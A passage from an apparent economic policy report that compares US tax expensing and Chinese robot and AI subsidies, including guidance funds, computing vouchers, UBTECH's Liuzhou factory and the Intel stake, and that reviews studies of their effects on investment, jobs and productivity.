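When an American firm buys a machine, the tax code normally makes it spread the deduction over several years, on the theory that the machine wears out gradually. Expensing lets the firm deduct the whole price at once. Congress introduced a partial version, called bonus depreciation, in 2002 to help a weak economy. The rate began at 30 percent of the price and reached 100 percent under the 2017 tax law, which also scheduled reductions from 2023 that brought it down to 40 percent by the start of 2025. The tax law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 permanently restored the 100 percent rate for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. Congress's tax estimators put the cost at about $363 billion over ten years.

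Almost any business can use the tax break, for almost any equipment with a tax life of 20 years or less. The Ohio furniture factory gets the same treatment for a robot, a delivery van or an oven, and the machine can be foreign or second-hand. Nobody has to approve the purchase beforehand.

A deduction is worth less the longer a firm has to wait for it. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and the firm pays the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent and discounts future money at 8 percent a year. Without expensing, the firm would deduct the price over eight tax years, because the standard seven-year schedule counts the first and last as half years.

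| Tax year | Deduction | Tax saved | Value at time of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,290 | $3,001 | $3,001 |
| 2 | $24,490 | $5,143 | $4,762 |
| 3 | $17,490 | $3,673 | $3,149 |
| 4 | $12,490 | $2,623 | $2,082 |
| 5 | $8,930 | $1,875 | $1,378 |
| 6 | $8,920 | $1,873 | $1,275 |
| 7 | $8,930 | $1,875 | $1,182 |
| 8 | $4,460 | $937 | $547 |
| Total | $100,000 | $21,000 | about $17,375 |

The spread-out deductions are worth as much as an immediate deduction of about 83 percent of the price. Expensing saves the firm the full $21,000 immediately, a gain of about $3,625, or 3.6 percent of the price. The gain as a share of the price is t(1 − z), where t is the tax rate and z is the present value of the deductions on one dollar of equipment. The gain is smaller when interest rates are lower. At 4 percent instead of 8, z is about 0.905 and the gain falls to 2 percent of the price. The 2025 law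 replaced a 40 percent bonus, so at an 8 percent interest rate it added only about 2.2 percent of the price.

### The same robot with a cash subsidy

If a Chinese city paid 15 percent of the same price on delivery, the buyer would save $15,000, about four times what expensing saves. If the money came two years later, as in the Guangzhou example, it would be worth about $12,860 at 8 percent interest. The firm might also owe tax on the subsidy. A factory buying just one such robot would get nothing from Guangzhou's equipment scheme, because it takes eight to reach the 5 million yuan minimum.

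China offers expensing, as the United States does, in addition to its subsidies. Until the end of 2027, Chinese firms can immediately deduct the full cost of any piece of equipment priced at up to 5 million yuan. At the ordinary Chinese tax rate of 25 percent, and with the other assumptions unchanged, this is worth about 4.3 percent of the price.

Expensing looks better if the firm is short of cash. In the first year, the American firm saves $21,000 in tax instead of $3,001. It gives back most of the difference in later years, when it has nothing left to deduct for the machine, so expensing works like an interest-free loan of about $18,000. A firm with no taxable profit gets no such loan, and a new company that loses money in its early years may wait a long time for the benefit. A Chinese grant does not depend on profit, but the firm has to pay the full price first.

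### What the Chinese subsidies did

Ma used differences in when cities introduced their subsidies. Ma compared each subsidised city with a weighted average of cities that never had a subsidy, choosing the weights so that the average followed a similar path before the subsidy began. Ma attributed any later gap to the subsidy. The sample had 63 subsidised cities and 219 others.

Applications for robotics patents rose by 13.6 percent after a subsidy began, and the number of new robot-making firms rose by 29.5 percent. Patents and new firms overall did not change significantly, so a general boom in the city does not by itself explain these increases. But the number of new manufacturing firms fell by 14 percent, and by 28 to 37 percent in the car, electronics and electrical industries, which use many robots. Revenue at large industrial firms rose by 7.8 percent and employment by 5.8 percent.

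Ma attributes this to the financing cost in the purchasing rule. Firms with good credit automate more and cut their prices, which deters new rivals. Ma then built a model of Chinese industry to estimate the economy-wide effect of a 20 percent subsidy. In the model, demand for robots rises by 65 percent and output by 1.2 percent, but total factor productivity (the output the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) falls by 2.4 percent because robots become concentrated in firms that were already large. People are slightly better off on average with a subsidy of 10 percent or less, and worse off with one above 20 percent. The average city's subsidy is 17.5 percent, close to the upper threshold.

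These results don't show directly that factories installed more robots, because Ma had no city-level data on robots in use. Ma used the numbers of patents and robot makers as stand-ins because so many cities subsidised local robots. Both numbers could rise in one city because robot makers moved there from a neighbouring city, with no increase in robots nationally.

The timing is also open to doubt. Su, discussing the later version by Hu and Ma, pointed out that the gap between cities that subsidised early and those that subsidised late was already widening before the first subsidy in 2014. Su also asked whether "large" firms are the ones with easy credit, and whether fewer new firms must mean lower productivity. The long-run figures look especially uncertain. Ma reports that the fall in new manufacturing firms reaches roughly 70 percent after five years, but the data on new firms end in 2019,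 so a five-year effect can only come from the two cities that began in 2014.

*The Future of Labor*, the Philadelphia Fed working paper that is the source of the 3.8 elasticity in the first section, uses firm-level data instead. A survey team visited 1,618 manufacturers in five provinces and recorded the machines (industrial robots and computer-controlled machine tools) they bought between 2015 and 2017, along with any subsidies.

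Only 171 of the firms had invested in such machines, and 37 of those had received a subsidy, which averaged about 12 percent. So nearly four fifths of the firms that automated did so without one. Some were probably too late to get one, since some cities capped their budgets, and some may have bought foreign robots in cities that paid only for domestic ones. But so few firms received subsidies that they are unlikely to have caused most of the automation.

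The researchers used differences in subsidy rates to estimate how automation affects the share of a firm's income that goes to wages. Simply comparing firms that automated with firms that did not could mislead, because a firm whose product suddenly sells well may buy robots and also pay out a smaller share of its income in wages, without the robots being the cause. Subsidy rates varied across cities and industries for reasons that had little to do with any one firm's luck. The researchers first estimated how much extra investment a higher rate produced, and then how the wage share changed with that investment. When machines became 1 percent cheaper, the wage share fell by about 0.26 percentage points, so a 12 percent subsidy would lower it by about 3 points. With an elasticity of 3.8, the subsidy would also raise the number of machines per production worker by about 60 percent.

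These effects are large, but the main calculations with firm-level subsidies cover only 143 firms, and the subsidy rates predicted investment weakly. The standard test for this gave a statistic between 2.9 and 7.9, and economists usually want at least 10. The preferred estimate comes from a second version of the calculations designed to fix this problem, and it applies only to firms that were already automating. Those firms produced about a quarter of the sample's output, and in the researchers' model, the wage share across all firms falls by only about one point over the period.

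Both Chinese studies can be right about employment. Large firms can employ more workers while spending a smaller share of their income on wages, if their sales grow faster than their payrolls.

### What bonus depreciation did

In the United States, bonus depreciation is worth more for equipment that firms would otherwise deduct slowly, so industries with long-lived machines gained more from it than industries that mostly buy computers. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Eric Zwick and James Mahon, 2017) used this difference to estimate the policy's effect from the tax records of more than 120,000 firms. It found that the policy raised investment in eligible equipment, relative to investment that did not qualify, by 10.4 percent between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010.

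Small firms responded 95 percent more than large ones, the opposite of what Ma found in China. Firms responded strongly only when the deduction gave them cash immediately, which fits the idea that expensing works partly as an interest-free loan. Chinese subsidies arrive after the purchase, which may be one reason they favour firms that can already borrow.

Two further studies measured the effect on jobs. *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (2020), by Daniel Garrett, Eric Ohrn and Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, compared counties whose industries gained a lot from bonus depreciation with counties whose industries gained little. Employment grew more in the first group, at a cost to the government of roughly $20,000 to $50,000 per job, but earnings per worker did not rise. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (2021), by E. Mark Curtis and co-authors including those three economists, used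 confidential census records on manufacturing plants. Plants that gained most raised investment by about 16 percent and employment by about 8 percent compared with other plants, with the strongest growth among production workers. Wages and productivity did not improve. The researchers concluded that the tax break lowered overall production costs, so plants expanded and used more of everything, and did not replace workers with machines.

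In *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs* (2021), Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang studied another tax rule, which lets firms deduct smaller purchases immediately. Only some states copied it into their own tax codes. Eligible firms bought more equipment and hired more skilled workers but cut routine-task jobs. Their total employment hardly changed, so firms can automate a good deal without changing their headcount much.

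The American studies seem to contradict the Chinese estimate that machines replace workers easily, most likely because they measure different machines. American firms used the tax break for all qualifying equipment, including lorries, presses and ovens, and many of these machines need an operator. The Philadelphia Fed researchers counted only robots and computer-controlled tools. Expensing probably leads a plant to hire when it buys a second press and to hire less when it buys a robot, but the second effect doesn't show up in the average across all equipment. All these studies compare places or plants, so some of the jobs gained in one county may have come from another.

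### Whether the US tax code favours machines

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, is the best-known case that it does. They calculated that payroll and income taxes took more than 25 percent of the value of labour. Taxes on equipment and software fell from about 10 percent in the 2010s to about 5 percent after the 2017 tax law, largely because of bonus depreciation.

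The harm comes from tasks where people and machines cost nearly the same. Suppose a task costs $100 if a worker does it and $115 if a machine does it, before any tax. A 25 percent tax raises the worker's cost to $125, while a 5 percent tax raises the machine's to about $121. The firm chooses the machine, and society spends $15 more than necessary. The worker loses the job, and there is no productivity gain that might have created jobs elsewhere. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the best mix of taxes, with higher rates on capital and lower ones on labour, would raise employment by about 4 percent. They argued that if Congress could not manage that, more modest reforms, including a tax on automation, could still raise employment by 1 to 2 percent.

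Defenders of expensing argue that it removes a penalty on machines and adds no subsidy. The corporate tax already lets a firm deduct wages in the year it pays them, so spreading out the deduction for a machine puts the machine at a disadvantage. In the $100,000 example, this makes the robot about 4.6 percent more expensive relative to labour than it would be with no corporate tax, and expensing eliminates the difference.

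This is correct for the corporate tax alone, but Acemoglu and his co-authors compared all taxes. Payroll taxes fall only on wages. Income tax also falls on interest, dividends and business profits, but even after counting those taxes, they found a much heavier total burden on labour than on equipment. The corporate tax also stops being neutral when a firm borrows to buy the machine, because the firm can deduct the interest as well as the whole price. The tax system as a whole may then subsidise the investment. Defenders of the deduction can still argue for keeping it and cutting taxes on work instead. Payroll taxes also pay for workers' pensions and health insurance in old age, so counting them entirely as a burden on labour exaggerates the gap.

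Another objection is that the 4 percent comes from a model, while Curtis and his colleagues observed actual plants and found that they hired workers. This is good evidence against the idea that cheaper equipment destroys factory jobs in general. It is weaker evidence against Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, whose argument concerns the particular machines that take over tasks.

Economists who accept that automation can hurt workers still disagree about taxing it. In a classic 1971 result, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government should tax people's incomes and purchases rather than the things firms use to produce, provided it can tax freely enough to compensate the losers. Taxing those things would make the economy produce less than it could. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning dropped the assumption about compensation in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) and found that a robot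 tax could be justified, but only at about 1 to 4 percent.

Few people would dispute the claim by Acemoglu and his co-authors that the United States taxes wages more heavily than equipment, but how much automation results is much less certain. China also favors machines over workers. Employers there owe social insurance contributions of roughly a quarter of wages, though many pay less than they should, and the cities' robot subsidies add to the bias.

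### Approval without mention of automation

Expensing lowers the after-tax cost of a robot, but the law doesn't mention robots or automation. By the definitions in the first section, whether it counts as state sanction depends on what the government has approved, and Congress has endorsed investment in equipment. Its members presented the 2025 law as help for business investment and manufacturing, and a firm that buys an oven and hires a baker has used it as intended. So it is hard to call expensing an endorsement of automation, even if it leads to some.

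Congress has renewed the policy repeatedly since 2002, and by 2025 economists had published plenty about its effects on work. A legislature that keeps a rule knowing its consequences bears some responsibility for them, but that doesn't mean it officially approves of them. By that standard, almost every tax would count as approval of something. A payroll tax also encourages automation, yet few people would describe it as a government's approval of robots.

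A more useful distinction is whether an official decides which projects get support. Dongguan fully endorsed automation, because it named replacing workers as its scheme's purpose and paid for it. Guangzhou's current scheme is worded more like the American law, since it covers most kinds of production equipment, but a district official has to judge whether each project fits industrial policy and can reject it. The Internal Revenue Service can refuse a deduction for a machine that does not qualify, but it does not judge whether the country needs the machine. A Chinese city can therefore steer its subsidies towards robots next year without changing the law, while Congress would have to pass a new law to do the same with tax breaks.

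### Why the results may not carry over to AI software

All of these studies are about physical equipment, and most of the data are from before 2020. A factory pays a large sum up front for a robot and hopes to earn it back over about ten years, so a subsidy, an early deduction or a cheap loan can affect whether it buys one. Companies usually rent AI software by the month or pay for each use, and even before the 2025 law they could deduct those fees as ordinary expenses in the year they paid them. Expensing therefore does almost nothing for an accounting firm that subscribes to a chatbot, but it does help the company that runs the chatbot, because servers qualify as equipment.

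The Guangzhou scheme misses most AI software for a similar reason. It covers industrial programs that come with a machine, such as design tools, but excludes management software and service fees. Much of the cost of adopting AI is staff time spent tidying data and changing how people work, and neither government's equipment policy pays for that. The 3.8 elasticity is based on robots and machine tools, so it does not show how readily a firm would replace a bookkeeper with an AI agent.

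The effect on small firms might be the opposite of the one Ma found. A new company that could never get a loan for a robot can afford a software subscription, which may make it easier to compete with large firms. Testing this guess would require tracking firms' spending on AI services, which the Chinese surveys of 2015 to 2017 did not do.

Chinese cities have started to write separate rules for AI. Under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026), projects that develop industry-specific models, AI agents and industrial software can receive up to 20 million yuan, and so can platforms that help manufacturers prepare their data. Most of this money goes to software developers, and factories are supposed to benefit from better software. Subsidizing the buyers of AI would be harder, because an inspector can photograph the nameplate on a robot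 but can't as easily check whether a firm uses the software it bought.

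## Public money, computing power and contracts for AI and robot makers

Subsidies like Shanghai's go mostly to software developers, so they help factories only indirectly. They lower r, the machine's yearly cost in the purchasing rule, only if the developers succeed and cut their prices. The same is true of Chinese governments' funding for robot makers and data centres, and of American support for chipmakers.

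### How a city becomes a shareholder

A government guidance fund works much like a venture capital fund in which a city or province is one of the investors. A city might put 300 million yuan into a 1 billion yuan fund, with state-owned companies, banks and private investors supplying the rest. The fund's manager buys shares in young companies and tries to sell them at a profit years later. If that works, the city gets its money back and can invest it again, which it could not do with a grant.

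Cities have usually required the fund's manager to invest some multiple of the city's contribution in local companies, or in companies that agree to move there. With a multiple of 1.5, a city that puts 300 million yuan into a 1 billion yuan fund requires 450 million to be invested locally. Cities can therefore use the funds to lure factories from other places. In January 2025 the State Council told local governments to stop setting up funds for that purpose and encouraged them to lower or drop the local investment requirement. It also told them not to punish managers for a loss on a single project, since a manager who fears any loss will avoid young companies.

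The funds have invested trillions of yuan, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of Chen and Rithmire. The state also sells AI. State-linked organisations account for nearly a quarter of the more than 1,177 generative AI services that companies had registered by early 2026.

The finance ministry and MIIT oversee the central government's National AI Industry Investment Fund, which has 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). American Affairs reports that provinces usually have to commit their own money to get a share of it. This requirement stretches central money and gives local officials a reason to care about results, but it probably favours rich places such as Hangzhou. The city, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, is developing its own $13 billion AI fund, which is larger than the national one.

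In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) of funding for the AI industry. Much of that will be loans, which lower a company's financing costs but have to be repaid.

### Vouchers for computing time

Guidance funds invest in selected companies, while computing vouchers help any eligible company that rents time in a data centre. Beijing's vouchers also steer business to Chinese chipmakers by refunding more when the data centre uses Chinese-made chips. A start-up there that rents 2 million yuan of computing time can get back 40 percent, or 800,000 yuan, if the chips are Chinese-made, and 30 percent, or 600,000 yuan, if they are foreign.

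Computing vouchers cover a larger share of the cost than the 5 to 30 percent that cities typically pay towards a robot, but the sums are smaller. Shenzhen covers 50 percent for established firms and up to 60 percent for start-ups, and Shanghai covers as much as 80 percent of the cost of training a model. A typical voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*, and the largest, in Zhejiang, reach 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). At a 60 percent rate, a voucher of that size supports a computing bill of around 13 million yuan, which is enough to train a specialised model or run an existing one for customers, but far too little to train a frontier model.

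Since 2024 many cities have also issued model vouchers, which pay part of the cost of using a model built by another company. They are the closest AI equivalent of a robot purchase subsidy. Vouchers avoid some of the difficulty of checking software because officials can inspect the provider's bills for use, although the bills do not show whether the model did anything useful. Vouchers cover only models registered with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, so the subsidy also rewards developers who have obtained official permission.

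### Sending the work west

Vouchers increase the demand for computing, and the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" scheme increases the supply. In December 2023, the NDRC encouraged cities to issue vouchers as part of its guidance for the scheme. The west has cheap power, empty land and, in many places, cool air that cuts the cost of cooling servers.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal from Shanghai to a data centre 1,500 kilometres away takes at least 15 milliseconds to go there and back. That delay is too short to matter when training a model for three weeks, but it might matter when a controller has to stop a moving robot arm, so that kind of computing tends to stay near the factory.

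Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province in the south-west, shows what the scheme can do. It has no leading AI developers, but it has hydroelectric power and a mild climate, and American Affairs counts more than 50 data centres there. In Gui'an New Area, a development zone in the province, the power company has built five substations and 130 transmission lines for the data centres and is building another substation that will add four gigawatts. In the United States, permits and a grid connection alone can take up to a decade. Still, Guizhou's total AI computing capacity equals roughly 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which American Affairs puts at about a quarter of the capacity of Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Export controls on chips account for part of the difference, and fast construction cannot make up for them.

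In March 2025 Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review that, by some Chinese estimates, up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was idle. Many local governments and inexperienced investors had built data centres suited to training models just as demand was moving towards running them. Yet in the first quarter of 2025, demand at Gui'an's data centres was more than six times what it had been a year earlier. Both reports can be true, because computing suited to current demand can be scarce while other capacity is idle.

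### From Liuzhou's budget to UBTECH's robots

The government of Liuzhou, a car-making city in southern China's Guangxi region, invested 200 million yuan (about $27 million) in the Shenzhen humanoid robot maker UBTECH. The aim was to bring the company into the supply chains of local carmakers. UBTECH also got land, nearby suppliers and potential customers. One potential customer, the state-owned carmaker Dongfeng Liuzhou Motors, announced a plan to use 20 of UBTECH's Walker S1 robots in its plant.

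The Liuzhou plant made its first Walker S2, a newer model, in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids for 820 million yuan that year, according to Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). The count covers only robots over 160 centimetres tall and leaves out toys and remote-controlled machines.

On 12 September 2026 UBTECH opened a much larger factory in Liuzhou. *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026) describes a 14,000-square-metre plant designed to finish a robot every ten minutes and more than 10,000 a year. Humanoids unload boxes and carry parts, while robot arms and lifting machines help with final assembly. Each robot contains more than 2,000 screws, and a computer system controls and records how tightly each screw is fastened.

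At one robot every ten minutes, the new plant could build its planned 10,000 robots a year in about 1,700 hours, or some 210 days of single eight-hour shifts. A second shift could double output, but the bottleneck is demand. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, about 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). A full year at that pace would use only 18 percent of the plant's planned capacity. The company lost 339 million yuan in those six months, 23 percent less than in the same period of 2025.

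The purchasing rule suggests why private buyers have held back. UBTECH earned about 640,000 yuan per full-size robot in the first half of 2026, down from 760,000 in 2025. Over five years, 640,000 yuan comes to 128,000 a year, before electricity and repairs. Michael Tam, UBTECH's chief brand officer, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the robots were 30 to 50 percent as productive as people, and only at certain tasks. If a worker costs 100,000 yuan a year and the robot does half as much, it replaces 50,000 yuan of labour per shift, so it would have to work almost round the clock to pay for itself.

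The consultancy ChoZan's page *UBTECH Robotics* reports a 264 million yuan purchase by the coastal city of Fangchenggang in Guangxi. That is equal to nearly a fifth of the 1.4 billion yuan of humanoid robot orders that UBTECH reported for 2025 on Shenzhen Government Online.

It is hard to know how much Liuzhou's investment changed. UBTECH had 4.92 billion yuan in cash at the end of 2025, about 25 times the city's investment, so it could probably have built a factory without Liuzhou. The city more likely influenced where the factory went. That may be good for Liuzhou, since the plant brings jobs and suppliers. China as a whole gains only if UBTECH makes robots better or more cheaply in Liuzhou than it would have elsewhere.

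### What Washington offers

Under the CHIPS Act, the Commerce Department agreed with a chipmaker on a grant for particular factories, then paid it in instalments as the company reached construction and production milestones. The Taiwanese company TSMC won up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona plants on these terms, and Intel won up to $7.86 billion.

In August 2025 the Trump administration rewrote Intel's agreement. The government bought 433 million new shares for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each, using $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. The administration also removed the project milestones, so Intel got its money sooner and with less obligation to build. Washington thus gave up some control over factory building in return for its stake, unlike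 Liuzhou, which bought shares to get a factory. Intel traded above $35 at the end of 2025, which gives taxpayers a paper profit but doesn't mean that Intel is making more chips.

The investment closest to robotics is in magnets. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes the kind of magnet that robot motors need. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price.

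President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Energy Department is to combine its supercomputers, its laboratories' data and AI models in one platform. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have agreed to take part. In December the department announced a little over $320 million for early work.

A July 2025 order directed US agencies to speed up reviews of large data centres, generally those needing more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to make federal land available for them. The Energy Department chose sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Companies pay for the buildings and equipment. In most cases, federal officials cannot overrule a county zoning board or state utility regulator, so a developer with a federal permit may still have to wait for electricity.

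The Defense Department is also a customer. In summer 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

### Public money beside private money

The four big American technology companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, or about $1.8 billion a day. The table shows how long they would take to spend as much as each public programme.

| Public money | Amount | Equivalent private spending |
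|---|---|---|
| Liuzhou's investment in UBTECH | $27 million | 22 minutes |
| Genesis Mission, early funding | $320 million | 4 hours |
| The four Defense Department AI contracts, at their ceilings | $800 million | 11 hours |
| China's national AI fund | $8.2 billion | 5 days |
| Federal stake in Intel | $8.9 billion | 5 days |
| CHIPS Act manufacturing incentives | $39 billion | 22 days |
| Bank of China's AI funding | $137 billion | 11 weeks |

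The comparison understates Chinese support because it leaves out most of the 2,000 local guidance funds. Public money also matters more when private money is scarcer. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, or less than $18 billion a year, so the national AI fund equals almost half a year of its spending.

A quick grid connection is probably worth more to American data centres than any grant the federal government could afford. Grants matter more where private investors are reluctant. Investors willingly paid for AI servers but doubted Intel's factories, and the government put its money into Intel.

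### What a government customer can teach a product

A contract can also give an AI company data. For example, a police department might hire a firm to match faces in street camera footage. The firm could train its system on the department's video, which may be far more than it could collect alone. It could then sell the improved software to shops and office buildings at little extra cost, because the same algorithm can serve many customers.

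Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman looked for this effect in China's facial recognition industry in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). They collected firms' contracts with public security agencies and lists of the software each firm had released, separating commercial products from those made for government. They used each agency's capacity to collect surveillance video to estimate how much data came with its contracts. After winning a contract, firms working for data-rich agencies produced substantially more commercial software than firms working for data-poor ones.

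The comparison is useful because both groups of firms had gained a government customer, along with its money and prestige. The firms with data-rich contracts also released more software for storing and moving data, which fits with their having more data to manage. The result held when the economists tested for differences between places, such as the chance that those with many cameras also have more commercial customers. A larger doubt is how far the result applies to other products. Police video is very similar to what a shop's security system records, but tax files would be much less useful for a chatbot.

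American rules limit this kind of reuse. In April 2025 the White House budget office told civilian agencies to write contracts that bar companies from training commercial AI on non-public government data unless the agency agrees. The Genesis Mission gives companies a way to work with federal scientific data, so it could become an exception, depending largely on who owns the resulting models.

For Chinese robot makers, data may be the most valuable part of a government sale. Hao Chen says in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia interview that language models learn from text, while a factory robot has to judge distances and predict how objects will move. Several Chinese cities have opened centres where people guide robots through everyday tasks and record the movements as training data. A city that buys robots for such a centre gives the maker revenue and a chance to train its robots.

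### Subsidies and productivity

*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) uses productivity data to test whether Chinese government subsidies went to promising firms and helped them improve. It covers companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges, which have had to disclose these subsidies since 2007. The total rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. The paper compares each firm's productivity with that of others in its industry, then examines which firms received subsidies and how their productivity changed afterward.

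Subsidies tended to go to larger and more profitable firms, but also to less productive ones. Productivity fell slightly after firms received the money, and subsidies labelled for research or equipment upgrades did not raise it either. Employment rose in the year of a subsidy and fell the year after, possibly because some firms hired people to qualify. Consultants and managers in three eastern cities told the researchers that firms often hire brokers to find and apply for subsidies in return for a share of the money. A firm that does this can receive a subsidy without changing its plans.

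Branstetter and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. Officials may give money to firms already heading for trouble. The productivity measure also relies on sales revenue, so a subsidised firm that made more goods but cut its prices faster than its rivals could look less productive than it was.

Branstetter and Li (2022) looked more closely at one plan in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* The government never published a list of the firms it supported, so they searched annual reports for the plan's name and treated manufacturers that mentioned it as beneficiaries. They compared 718 beneficiaries with 939 other manufacturers, before and after the first mention. The beneficiaries received about 20 percent more in innovation subsidies, and their research spending rose by about 0.45 percent of sales. Average research spending across the sample was just under 4 percent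 of sales. The paper's abstract reports little evidence of this increase in research spending, but its results and conclusion show one. The researchers found no clear gain in patents, productivity or profit margins.

Those results held when the economists extended the data to 2021, but six years may still be too short for the benefits of research to appear. The method also has a weakness, because even the increase in innovation subsidies was no longer statistically significant when they classed whole industries as beneficiaries instead of relying on annual reports.

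Both studies count cash subsidies but leave out share purchases, cheap land and government orders, which matter most in Liuzhou. UBTECH isn't in the data because it listed in Hong Kong, and only in 2023. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, with Wenwei Peng, studied state-backed investment funds in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024) and got a more favourable result. The government funds chose firms with weaker early results than private funds did, but those firms then grew faster, and private investors often followed the government's lead. This doesn't contradict Branstetter's findings, because firms can grow more easily than they can become more productive, especially with official help. But it weakens the claim that Chinese officials simply back losers.

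Kennedy (2026), in *The Power of Innovation*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds successes in electric vehicles and pharmaceuticals and failures in commercial aircraft and advanced chips, and expects this uneven record to continue. Public money can fail to produce even a small product. China's government gave producers over $20 million to make the tips of ballpoint pens, and a state steel company announced success in 2017, but imports of the tips were still growing in 2023. Kennedy blames a wider weakness in high-precision machining, which is also a problem for robot makers. Chen says they still struggle with precise control, above all with the hand.

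### Why provinces build too much

The competition that spreads an industry quickly across China also leads to overcapacity, which is more capacity than firms can use at a profit. If buyers want 20,000 humanoid robots next year and an efficient factory makes 10,000, two factories are enough. But five provinces might each back one, because each governor gets a new plant, local suppliers and a project that superiors will notice, while other provinces bear part of the lost sales. China could then make 50,000 robots.

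In an ordinary market, three of the factories would close. But a province may own shares in its factory, a state bank may have lent to it, and closing it would mean admitting a mistake. Many city subsidies already protect local producers by paying only for locally made robots. Officials can also keep the factory going with another loan or tell local agencies to buy its robots. Prices then fall until even the well-run factories lose money.

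The humanoid robot industry has some of the symptoms. In November 2025 the NDRC said that China had more than 150 humanoid robot makers and warned about a flood of similar products. Chen expects that if engineers solve the technical problems, the industry could repeat the history of solar panels and electric cars, with falling prices and a surge of exports. But Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers' Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* attributes the makers' losses in early 2026 to research spending, which is normally heavy in a young industry. Some makers are also profitable. Unitree, one of the largest, earned 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

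The sales figures are too inconsistent to show how large the excess is. An industry official said that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 97 percent of the world total (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). But AgiBot, another Chinese maker, cites a research firm's estimate that its 9,700 robots were 43.1 percent of the world market, which implies a total of only about 22,500. Small robots may explain some of the gap, since fewer than 6 percent of the 16,123 humanoids UBTECH sold in the same six months were full-size.

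Xi Jinping was criticising this pattern in July 2025 when he complained that provinces were all choosing the same industries. The People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, explained his complaint as a call to modernise carefully and avoid running up debt for quick results. A month later the State Council sent AI Plus to every province. Officials were therefore told both to avoid crowding into AI and to apply it everywhere. They could do both by using AI in local industries without building new AI companies, but that brings them less attention.

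Some provinces do specialise. Guizhou concentrates on data centres because of its power and climate, and American Affairs found that Beijing had not assigned it that role. Geography limits the duplication of data centres more than that of robot factories, which can be built almost anywhere with suppliers and road access.

### When waste pays off

A policy can succeed even if it leads to costly overcapacity. In an earlier CSIS estimate, Kennedy found that Chinese government support for electric vehicles totaled about $231 billion between 2009 and 2023. Much of it went to companies that no longer exist, but China now leads the world in electric cars and their batteries. A failed carmaker's engineers and suppliers can go to work for a better one, so a city that loses money on a carmaker may still help the industry.

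Manufacturers' costs also tend to fall as they gain experience. If each doubling of total output cut the cost of a robot by 20 percent, a rate that economists have seen in some industries, the four doublings from 1,000 robots to 16,000 would bring the cost down to 41 percent of its starting level. A 640,000 yuan robot would then cost about 262,000. Working one shift at half a worker's speed, it would save 52,000 yuan a year and nearly pay for itself in five years. Subsidised factories that lose money today could therefore make automation profitable for thousands of buyers later.

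This argument can easily be misused to excuse any loss as an investment in learning. Economists who studied Chinese shipbuilding found that subsidies greatly increased output and world market share but brought little lasting profit or innovation, and that the costs exceeded the benefits. Branstetter and colleagues cite that work as a warning. The case for subsidies is strongest when costs fall quickly, many buyers benefit and weak producers eventually close. Robot makers may meet the first two conditions, but the third is the hardest for local governments.

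In the US, private investors bear most of this risk. If AI revenue is too low to justify spending $650 billion a year, lenders and shareholders, including pension funds, will take the losses. Something similar happened around 2000, when telephone companies laid far more optical fibre than customers needed and many went bankrupt. Internet companies later bought that capacity cheaply. AI chips may be less useful to later buyers, because fibre lasts for decades and a chip can become outdated within several years. Data centre buildings and power lines will last longer than the chips.

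Washington can also back the wrong company. Under the Obama administration, the Energy Department lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid it early, and guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011. A lender with many loans can absorb a loss like Solyndra's, but the Intel stake is a much larger bet on a single company. Intel lost almost $19 billion in 2024 and has struggled to find outside customers for its factories. If it can't find them, the government, as owner of a tenth of the company, will be tempted to give it more money or press other American firms to buy its chips, much as a Chinese province is tempted to protect its own robot maker.

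## Rules on which AI systems and robots may be sold

A company that gets public money to build an AI model or a robot may still need a government's permission to sell it. China's internet regulator checks chatbots and other generative AI services before developers can offer them to the public. American developers need no such approval for a general-purpose model, and President Trump has tried to stop the states from adding their own rules. But since July 2026 the US government has kept most new foreign-made mobile robots out of the country, which makes some kinds of automation more expensive.

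### How a chatbot gets onto the Chinese register

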